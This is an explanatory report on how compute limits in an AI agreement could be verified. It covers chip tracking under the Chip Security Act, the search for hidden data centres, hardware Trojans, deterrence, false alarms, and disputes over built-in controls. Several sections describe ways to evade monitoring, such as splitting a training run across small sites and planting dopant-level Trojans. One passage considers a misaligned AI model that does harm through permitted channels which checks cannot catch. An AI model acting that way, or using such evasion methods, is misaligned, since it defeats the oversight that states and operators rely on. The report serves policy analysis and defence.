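The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster says NVIDIA took a different view in private. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalls that the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

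This is one sponsor's recollection, but other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. The trial on H100 chips worked, and Reuters reported in 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres. Inspections, which need no new technology, would also satisfy the June text. It is fairer to call tracking untested than infeasible, because a demonstration by a willing owner is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a smuggler.

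Industry also objects on commercial grounds, whether or not tracking is feasible. Trade groups say in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors. If buyers did switch to chips outside the register, the verifier would know where a smaller share of the world's chips are.

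#### Progress through Congress

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and a scandal around NVIDIA's chief executive had added to the pressure to keep it there. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put the Act in the final defence bill. Negotiators had made minimal changes to the Act and two related bills.

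As of 5 December, the Act was not yet law. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Senate leaders had started work on a larger package that might include the defence bill, and hoped to pass it before government funding ran out on 11 December. Members of Congress were still arguing about the defence bill's provisions on Iran and Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

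### NVIDIA's own tracking software

NVIDIA has built its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Modern Diplomacy's *Nvidia Develops Location-Tracking Tech to Combat AI Chip Smuggling* (December 2025) described the planned technology as an optional software update that would estimate which country a chip was in from the communication delay between it and NVIDIA's servers.

The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but provides cryptographic attestation only for the last two. The evidence is therefore weaker for the widely used H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips.

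On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool. It will also check customers' sites after delivery, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. NVIDIA gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply. Most other customers can choose whether to use the tool. Even if they use it, NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive their location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

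NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a useful trial, but only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

### Chips that nobody declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten also start their analysis of hidden chips from Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI had used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the data centres that held 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. It looked only for large sites, so a full search would probably find many more.

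Finding out who owns the chips is easier. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder and leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that large would still be worrying, because a million H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

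New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Verifiers could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and if that failed, states could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a secret factory could make frontier chips today. If tracking new chips worked, verifiers would have to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began, and any they missed would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

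### Why small sites escape notice

A data centre's cooling equipment is its most distinctive feature from above. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out.

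This clue disappears below about 10 megawatts. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In a test sample, it detected every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small number, but the result fits the change in cooling equipment.

The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes, along with the time each site would need for a training run if the chips can each do 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilization.

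| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 79 years | 290 days |

A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would take most of a decade to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but only a month to exceed MIRI's stricter limit of 10^24 FLOP. An agreement has to lower its limit as algorithms improve. Each reduction makes it practical for smaller sites to exceed the limit, and there are far more of those to search.

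Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But small sites are again harder to find. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. The verifier would also need the power company's cooperation, which a cheating state could block. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state could close its airspace to them. Workers may report a site, but small sites employ fewer people.

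The other parts of verification don't depend on size in this way. Monitoring works about as well on a registered chip whether its owner has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, although a lower limit means monitoring more owners, which costs more. MIRI's treaty would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. That may be possible for registered groups, but no method described here could reliably find an unregistered group of that size from outside.

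All these figures assume that owners aren't trying to hide their sites. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but an agreement between rivals can't easily rely on abilities that neither side will describe.

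### Spreading one run over many sites

A prover can also split a large run among several small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would have about as much compute as the 10,000-chip site in the table, but each would have the cooling equipment of a hospital or hotel. If splitting the run didn't slow it, the ten sites would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, compared with eight years for one of them alone.

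The sites would have to exchange updates, but a method such as DiLoCo could let them do so rarely. If each site sent one uncompressed set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients (1.34 terabytes) an hour, it would need about 3 gigabits per second on average, which a commercial fibre line can carry. The sites would still lose some efficiency, but a state that wanted to hide a run might accept that.

A rule that applies only to sites above a certain size would miss this run. An inspector who found one of the sites would see only 1,000 chips, and would need evidence of the traffic or the workload to discover that they were part of a larger run.

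More sites give the verifier more chances to find one. If it had an independent 10% chance of finding each of ten sites, it would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. That might be enough to deter a covert adversary, but it is worse than the near-certainty of spotting an undisguised 10,000-chip site from space. The chances are also not fully independent, because a state that has worked out how to hide one site can hide the others in the same way.

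Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training over slow connections could eventually move to consumer graphics cards as well. Their analysis excludes these cards, and the June text of the Chip Security Act exempts them. Many are already in private homes, so a verifier could not control them by watching a few factories and data centres.

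## Whether rivals could rely on the evidence

A verifier who has found all the chips still has to decide whether to trust the devices that report on them. A rival state may have designed, made or had access to a device, and could have planted a flaw in it. Views on hardware differ most sharply over this question of trust. Petrie and Aarne think rivals could come to trust the same processor, while Cankaya would avoid relying on a shared one.

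### Trusting the same chip

The prover worries that a monitoring chip will leak its secrets or shut down its computers, while the verifier worries that the chip will report good behaviour whatever the prover does. A *hardware Trojan*, a flaw deliberately built into a chip during design or manufacture, could cause any of these problems.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on chips from design to manufacture and finds that no single defence gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues pick out three of these attacks. A supplier could hide a flaw in a ready-made circuit that the chip's designer buys. A factory could alter the *dopants*, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. Someone could also swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging.

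Dopant attacks are especially hard to find. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed a way to make them in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014). Such a Trojan adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it, according to Cankaya's *A system overview*. Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice, but this is only slightly reassuring because a good Trojan would escape notice.

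Ilhan and colleagues leave open the possibility of trust. They recommend combining several defences, applying the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do the most harm, and having neutral authorities verify production.

### The record of nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They want to confirm that a warhead is real before a state dismantles it. They can do this by measuring its radiation, but the measurements also reveal secrets about its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on *information barriers*, devices that measure the radiation but show only "pass" or "fail".

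Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that both sides have to trust the device that measures a warhead's radiation. The warhead's owner has to be sure that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that no hidden switch changes the result. After almost thirty years of work, no device had satisfied both sides. To be confident in the result, an inspector might need to examine the device after the measurement, when it could still contain the owner's secrets.

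Most of the early devices used ordinary computer processors, and one ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead used an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 1970s processor, the 6502, has only about 4,200 transistors. Its designers are unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. The computer could detect subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that counts neutrons without any digital logic. It uses about 500 separate parts, each large enough for an inspector to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. In a test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues warn that someone could still substitute a bad part during manufacture or shipping. They leave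 the procedure for certifying the device, and checks on the detector and cables, to later work.

A shared monitoring chip for AI would be far more complex than the 6502. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose would have about 1/192 of the computing power of a leading AI chip. If transistor count scales with computing power, a processor with 1/192 of the power of even the older H100 would have about 400 million transistors, roughly 100,000 times as many as the 6502.

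Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful, arguing that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI would be no worse than those that arms control has managed. The failure of information barriers does not contradict this, because agreements between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem. Kowitt and colleagues point out that these agreements emphasised missiles and bombers rather than warheads.

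Counting AI chips is like counting missiles, but checking what a chip has computed is more like looking inside a warhead. Baker calls for two preparations. One is to develop a secure and private way to check hardware during an inspection, which researchers have not yet done. The other is to start with an incomplete verification system that has the legal powers to close its gaps quickly when governments are willing.

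Cankaya's plan for outside monitoring avoids using a shared processor, partly because of this record. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* likewise describes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

But each side still needs processors it trusts. *A system overview* treats as untrusted any processor that a state did not make and assemble at home. A state without advanced chip factories would find that condition hard to meet. The paper also acknowledges that securing the supply chain for a single component, the signal processor that turns light from a cable into data, takes years even when only one side has to trust it.

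### How FlexHEG's designers would build trust

Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to make a planted flaw less likely to work:

- Compare detailed scans of randomly chosen chips with the processor's published design.
- Use *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users configure after manufacture. Their regular structure may make irregularities easier to spot. Users can also arrange the same logic in many different ways, so an attacker can't easily predict which part of the chip to sabotage.
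- Put processors from three manufacturers in each device and follow the majority, so that one compromised processor can't decide the result.

Aarne and Petrie would also supervise production. Each bloc would have staff in the factory, and the organisers would randomly assign processors to testing sites and finished devices to customers. An attacker who got a bad batch through the factory then couldn't arrange to buy it. Finally, experts would thoroughly examine one finished device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

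1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

This assumes that the experts recognise every bad device they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 39%, and it could be much lower for dopant-level Trojans. Checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

Sampling also gives almost no protection against an attacker who needs only one compromised device, because the chance of examining that device is 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model, while breaking rules on AI development would take many. Sampling therefore protects the verifier against secret training much better than it protects the prover against theft.

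The published design could itself contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest rivals design some components together, so that each side must justify its choices to the other. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because experts have better methods for proving that a processor's logic is correct than for proving that an enclosure resists tampering.

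Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to break. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend this for the guarantee processor, because its maker could use a hidden flaw to restrict the rival's computing.

These measures would make a large conspiracy difficult, but Petrie and Aarne concede that a subtle flaw in the design would still be possible. For example, a state that helped design an enclosure might leave it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. They say such weaknesses may be very hard to guard against. Rivals have not accepted much simpler devices for warheads, and no one has shown that they would accept one this complex.

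### Deterring a party that fears being caught

Neither side of this dispute claims its devices would be impossible to defeat. Both rely on the idea of a covert adversary, from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). Cryptographers had usually designed protocols to guard against either people who follow the rules but try to learn secrets or people who will do anything to cheat. Protection against the second group took a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell argued that many companies, politicians and diplomats are willing to cheat, but not if they are likely to be caught.

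They measure protection by a *deterrence factor* ε, the minimum chance that honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In their main protocol, one party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of a computation. The other opens all but one at random to check them, then uses the last. Each secret input bit is also split into m random pieces. The protocol achieves

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

With three copies and three pieces, the chance of detecting cheating (ε) is 50%. With ten of each, it is about 90%. This takes much less computation than near-certain protection, but Aumann and Lindell stress that some cheating may still succeed.

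*A system overview* applies the idea to states. If D is the chance of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the gain from cheating, the threat deters cheating when

D × C > G.

This version assumes that a state caught cheating keeps what it gained. If it loses the gain when caught, the condition becomes D × C > (1 − D) × G, which is easier to meet. With a 96% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 1.04 times the gain if the state keeps it, but only 0.04 times if the state loses it. A verifier who discovers a secret training run before it finishes therefore needs a much smaller threat than one who discovers it after the state has the model. With a 20% chance of detection, timing matters less, because the penalty has to be at least five times the gain if the state keeps it and four times if the state loses it.

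The risk of being caught is least likely to deter a state when cheating offers an enormous gain. A state that expects a secret lead in AI to bring lasting dominance might accept almost any penalty. If it could keep that lead after being caught, even certain detection might not deter it.

A cheating state's own estimate of D also matters. *A system overview* acknowledges that a state could secretly practise on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that worked reliably, but replies that a real attack would have to get past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt. That is a good reply if some layers are hard to copy. For example, a state that practises on a network tap it has bought still can't practise evading an informant it doesn't know about.

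A reader of Cankaya's plan raised a different objection, that an honest operator might have a *misaligned* AI model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The threat of punishment might not deter such a model, because its goals might not depend on what happens after it is caught. It could also do harm through permitted channels. The hashes would match and recomputation would succeed, because the model did produce the recorded outputs.

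The objection seems right. Detection could still help if someone recognised the harm in time, since an honest operator would want to shut the model down. The covert-adversary argument applies to the governments and companies that run AI systems, and there is no good reason to extend it to the systems themselves.

### False alarms

Deterrence also depends on what an alarm proves. Suppose a verifier makes 10,000 checks a day, and an honest record has a 0.1% chance of failing because of a hardware fault, a software bug or a rounding difference. That gives

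10,000 × 0.001 = 10

alarms a day without any cheating. If one record in 10,000 is false and the checks always catch false records, the verifier gets about 11 alarms a day, and only one is real. The prover can blame any of them on a malfunction.

*A system overview* calls this the attribution problem. If the verifier accepts such excuses too easily, cheating becomes less risky. If a violation has a 96% chance of triggering an alarm, and the verifier then has a 25% chance of proving the cause, the chance of punishment is only 24%, so the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter cheating. But if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The paper cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

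Another reader of the plan suggested that a patient cheat could stay within the normal error rate until the verifier learned to ignore alarms. Whether this works depends on how precisely the verifier knows that rate. The number of alarms an honest prover causes typically varies by about three from day to day, so three extra alarms in one day are weak evidence of cheating. Over 100 days, an honest prover would cause about 1,000 alarms, give or take 32, so three extra a day would add 300 and be obvious. But if the verifier knows only that the error rate is between 0.08% and 0.13%, an honest prover could cause anywhere from 800 to 1,300 alarms, and a total of 1,300 would not be evidence of cheating.

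Repeating a failed check removes many errors that occurred during the check itself. If an honest record has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each time, it will fail twice in a row about once in a million checks, or once every 100 days at 10,000 checks a day. Repetition doesn't help if a fault corrupted the original answer, or if the checker makes the same mistake every time, as an AI inspector might when it misjudges whether a request was harmful. A failed hash check is therefore much stronger evidence than an AI model's judgment of what a customer intended.

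#### Disclosure in stages

For the remaining alarms, *A system overview* suggests that the parties agree in advance on a series of investigations that reveal more at each stage, until they can distinguish a fault from cheating. It doesn't specify the stages, but they could be:

1. The audit facility repeats the check on different equipment.
2. The prover opens neighbouring records and the fault logs of the machines involved.
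3. Inspectors from both sides test the chips that produced the answer.
4. A third party that both sides accept examines everything connected with the record.

If each of the first three stages explained 90% of the alarms that reached it, ten alarms a day would lead to a full investigation about once every 100 days. The parties would need trials to find out whether 90% is realistic.

The prover must not be able to stop the process by refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation rules offer a precedent for assuming the worst. The parties would also have to limit how often the verifier could demand the later stages. Otherwise, the verifier could use false alarms as an excuse to collect secrets.

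Other states may need convincing too. Cryptographers have extended Aumann and Lindell's model so that a party that detects cheating receives a certificate it can show to others but can't forge to frame an innocent party. A similar certificate would be useful in a treaty, but it could prove only a technical mismatch. The parties would still have to establish whether the mismatch was deliberate.

### Whether six layers are really independent

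Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of evidence rather than relying on any single device. They argue that each layer could verify compliance alone if states fully implemented it. The table lists each layer's main weaknesses.

| Layer | Main weaknesses | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Untrusted suppliers, flaws that attackers can exploit | Partly, but a state could probably get around them |
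| Network taps | Difficult to install, secure and analyse | No, although many components exist |
| Sensors such as power meters | Nobody can yet reliably convert readings into declared work | No, only small experiments |
| Whistleblowers | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Some people lie well | Yes |
| National intelligence | Hard for other states to check | Yes |

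The chance of missing a violation depends greatly on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If they are independent, all six miss it with probability 0.5^6, or 1.6%. If the three technical layers always fail together, they count as one, and the probability rises to 0.5^4, or 6.3%. If the three layers that depend on people also always fail together, it rises to 0.5^2, or 25%.

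The technical layers share several weaknesses. None of them covers a hidden data centre. Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse their evidence, so one flaw in that cluster could undermine both. A state that can corrupt the chip supply chain might compromise both the chips and the devices that monitor them.

Whistleblowing and interviews become less useful if only a few loyal people know about the violation. Even a large group may keep quiet for a while. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests, and they expect a state could use hundreds of specialists.

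Intelligence agencies can search for such a group without waiting for one of its members to come forward. Aarne and Petrie suggest watching for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, which might indicate a secret project. They also note that agencies have found undeclared military nuclear sites for the IAEA to investigate. But agencies can be wrong, as they were about Iraq, and may be unwilling to reveal how they know something.

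Baker and colleagues are most convincing when they argue that the technical and human layers fail for different reasons. An engineer can still report a forged power reading, and recomputation can still expose a forged record when engineers stay loyal and say nothing. Their claim that there are six separate assurances is less convincing, and two or three groups is probably a fairer count.

The layers that are ready are also the hardest to measure, and Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three human layers as unclear. In July 2025, they expected states to be able to get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. Since then, researchers have made exact recomputation more practical and tested some monitoring methods on a small scale, but nobody has shown that a complete system can withstand a hostile state.

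### Tests that could settle the dispute

Researchers could measure some of the facts in dispute. A pilot in a working data centre could show how often honest work fails a check. If 3,000 independent checks of honest work produced no false alarms, the operators could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. The same confidence in a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million checks without a false alarm. The pilot would have to include software updates, broken chips and normal changes in demand, because a rate measured in a quiet laboratory could be far too low.

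Tests could also show whether inspectors can find bad chips. Aarne and Petrie want authorised groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process, with rewards for success. If such a group secretly added Trojans to 100 chips and inspectors found 90, the parties could replace the assumption behind the 63% figure with a measured detection rate of 90%. A low rate would support Cankaya's view that rivals should not depend on a shared chip.

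Public tests are better than secret ones for this purpose. Companies often keep the details of physical defences secret to make attacks harder, but Aarne and Petrie point out that the likely attackers are the agreement's member states, which would know the details anyway. Publishing the details would also let independent researchers look for flaws. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for contests in which companies and intelligence agencies attack the proposed systems.

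A successful attack would show that a design needs changing, but a reported failure would be less conclusive, because an intelligence agency that found a serious flaw might keep it secret for later use. Each state would therefore also have to test the system with its own experts before relying on it.

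## What verification reveals and who would control the chips

Even if rival states trusted the equipment, a government might refuse to install it. The checks could reveal secrets even when working as intended, and whoever ran them could gain some control over the country's computers.

### What each method discloses

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the prover declares its model weights, training code, and training and usage data. It feeds these into secure equipment, and the verifier sees only what the equipment releases. The table compares what the verifier learns, when everything works, with what the prover has to store or put at risk.

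| Method | What the verifier learns | What the prover must store or expose |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Whether the sampled records are true | Weights, requests, answers and old software, which enter the checking facility |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a statement is true, and usually the model's architecture | Little, because weights and records stay on the prover's machines |
| Attestation | Which software a machine loaded | Source code for an auditor to read |
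| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | Unencrypted traffic, which passes through the gateway, and a stored copy of it |
| Power sensors | When chips are busy, and roughly what kind of work they do | A recording of each declared workload |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is, and that it has power | A list of chips and their owners |

Zero-knowledge proofs are the most private method but are still impractical for large training runs. Recomputation also reveals very little to the verifier, but it puts far more information at risk.

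If the checking facility releases only "pass" or "fail" for each of 3,200 checks a day, it can leak at most 3,200 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights would take over a million years, but a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about two hours. The verifier's equipment would have to report false failures to send a message, and an honest prover would notice them because it expects every check to pass. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a prover who knows which tests will run can predict part of the output and look for anything unexpected.

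An investigation may need more than fixed tests. Baker and colleagues consider letting people or AI agents question the data in several rounds, but they warn that involving people makes it harder to keep secrets. A human inspector will remember what they saw, whereas the parties can erase an AI agent after the investigation.

A more precise location check discloses more. A distant landmark server may show only which country a chip is in. Representative Bill Foster describes a more precise check in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), a talk about chip smuggling. A trusted device inside the data centre, perhaps a locked-down iPhone, would challenge each chip and expect a signed reply within 10 microseconds. Light travels 3 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 1.5 kilometres away. This would quickly reveal that someone had emptied a data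 centre, but it would also tie each chip to a particular site.

### When the answer is itself a secret

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which states may see verification as a threat to their systems or as interference in their domestic affairs. The conflict is sharpest when basic facts, such as the number or location of chips, reveal something else of strategic value. For example, the number of chips at a military site could show a rival how heavily the armed forces rely on AI. Cryptography can't solve this problem, because the rival learns the secret from the very fact being verified.

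The prover can at least make the statement less specific. "This run used less than 10^26 FLOP" hides whether the total was 10^24 or nearly 10^26, though it still reveals that the run took place. The parties can also use cruder instruments, such as power meters and bandwidth monitors, which the board notes can't attest to what happens inside a computation. These instruments therefore disclose less than a processor that reads the chip's data, but they also prove less.

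Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres less sensitive than the models inside them, because a competitor can't use the list directly. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because nuclear bases help deter attacks on themselves in a way that data centres don't. The list adds little to what satellites already show about sites above about 10 megawatts, but it reveals more about smaller ones.

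### Neutral data centres

For the most sensitive computations, the UN board proposes neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Baker and colleagues explain how rivals could divide the work of guarding a cluster:

- The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, so that it can believe the results.
- The prover controls the space around them. It limits what leaves by cable, blocks radio signals (possibly with a metal enclosure called a Faraday cage), watches the operators' screens, and searches people on their way out for storage devices.

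Baker and colleagues argue that a prover already takes the risk that someone will bribe a guard at its own data centres. The risk would probably be greater in a shared building, where the rival's staff have a reason to be present.

Scher and Thiergart warn that the parties might have to construct the building from scratch in a neutral country and could need years to agree on its hardware, since any company in the supply chain might have introduced a flaw. Open-source processors are easier to examine but far slower than leading AI chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips were insecure. This seems more likely to protect secrecy than accuracy, because a sealed room would make it hard for a sabotaged chip to send secrets out but would not stop it from producing a false result.

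The centre could be small, because about 1,200 H100s at full speed could check the 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example in a month. But the prover would have to send its weights abroad, and one building would hold the secrets of several states. Cankaya's sealed facility avoids both problems by staying inside the prover's own data centre, but there the prover could more easily expel the verifier. A neutral site is therefore most useful if the verifier fears expulsion more than the prover fears theft.

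### The case against built-in controls

Opponents of built-in controls object even to a device with no hidden flaws. If chips report on their owners, or stop working when an outsider withholds permission, one successful attack could affect a great many computers, and whoever holds the keys has power over all of them.

Security experts had much the same argument over *trusted computing* in the 2000s. An industry body, the Trusted Computing Group, promoted security chips that could let outsiders check which software a personal computer was running. One of these chips is the trusted platform module, which Aguirre and Millet used in their demonstration to certify AI training. Supporters said the chips would protect users from viruses and tampering. Critics objected that the chips could also restrict what owners did with their own computers, and the free-software activist Richard Stallman called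 the idea "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power, as if everyone had to use the same bank. He feared, for example, that a court could order a software company to censor a document on other people's machines.

Some critics proposed an *owner override*, which would let a physically present owner make the chip report whatever they chose. Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused, because outsiders could then no longer believe any report. AI verification involves the same conflict, and better engineering can't remove it, because a verifier can't rely on a report that the prover is free to change.

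#### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that tracking and remote-shutdown technologies in the chip amounted to a backdoor. In a statement quoted by TRT World, it mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA denied its chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control.

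At the time, the Chip Security Act was a bill less than three months old, and it did not require remote shutdown. American discussion of such features was apparently enough to give a rival government grounds for suspicion, or at least a pretext. NVIDIA also had to convince a sceptic that something did not exist, which is a common problem in verification.

NVIDIA set out its wider objections in August. Its main example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but let the government read them with keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and NVIDIA argues that the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence. NVIDIA accepts features such as remote wiping on phones, because they are optional and the user controls them. It compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote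 control for the customer's parking brake.

The Clipper comparison is a good argument against secret controls and keys held by one government. It is a weaker argument against a device with a published design that only signs a total, which gives nobody access to the owner's data. NVIDIA now treats reporting differently from shutdown. CBS News reports that the tracking tool NVIDIA is making compulsory for some overseas cloud companies will support audits by the US Commerce Department. Those customers will lose the choice that NVIDIA defended in 2025.

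#### Tracking as a target

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would create security risks, because chips that report their location would give attackers another way in and the reports could expose sensitive sites. Honest companies would pay for the system while smugglers sent false signals through other networks. Hoefer would prefer that governments vet customers and supervise resellers more closely.

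Timed, signed challenges largely answer the argument about false signals. The concern about exposing sites is stronger, because the Chip Security Act would allow a register of exported chips, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

### How proponents would limit the power

Proponents reply that a device can report without being able to stop anything. This is easiest to guarantee when the device physically can't interfere. For example, neither a probe around a power cable nor an optical splitter can switch off the chip. But all traffic passes through the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, so a sabotaged gateway could cut a data centre off from its customers.

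The separation between reporting and control is weakest inside the chip. A chip that signs reports already has a secret key and start-up checks. Foster says NVIDIA's modules also contain a trusted timer, and thinks making the start-up checks impossible to bypass probably requires only firmware changes. An update might therefore turn a reporting chip into one that needs permission to run, so the owner would have to trust whoever approves updates.

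Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This would stop one government from acting alone, but the parties could deadlock. If they must agree to send a shutdown command, the chips keep running during a deadlock, and an owner can block the command by disconnecting the chips. If they must instead agree to renew licences that expire, disconnecting doesn't help, but a deadlock eventually stops everyone's chips.

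Open designs would mainly address the fear of hidden functions. Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices to be simple, identical for all parties and open to inspection, with physical limits on what they can send. Keeping the devices off the internet would also make it harder for an attacker to sabotage many at once. But publishing a design doesn't change who controls the device. The specifications for trusted computing were also public, but critics still worried about how companies would implement them and who would be in charge.

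Finally, proponents would confine oversight to large clusters. Baker and colleagues say that governments might raise the threshold from thousands of chips to hundreds of thousands. The UN board describes a system that needs no new chips, in which developers would notify a government or international body before a large training run and cloud companies would check the notification before providing the computers. Neither plan would affect a small laboratory at first. But Baker and colleagues note that on-chip features and network taps might also monitor small deployments of frontier models, so a later government could widen the rules without new technology. Power meters would be harder to extend in this way, because a small job's power use can fall within their margin of error.

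### Foster's licensing plan

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. As introduced, the Chip Security Act required tracking but only ordered a study of licensing. Infobae points out that the Act would not let anyone disable a missing chip. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, Foster announced a stricter bill for the new year that would require chips to verify their licences before connecting.

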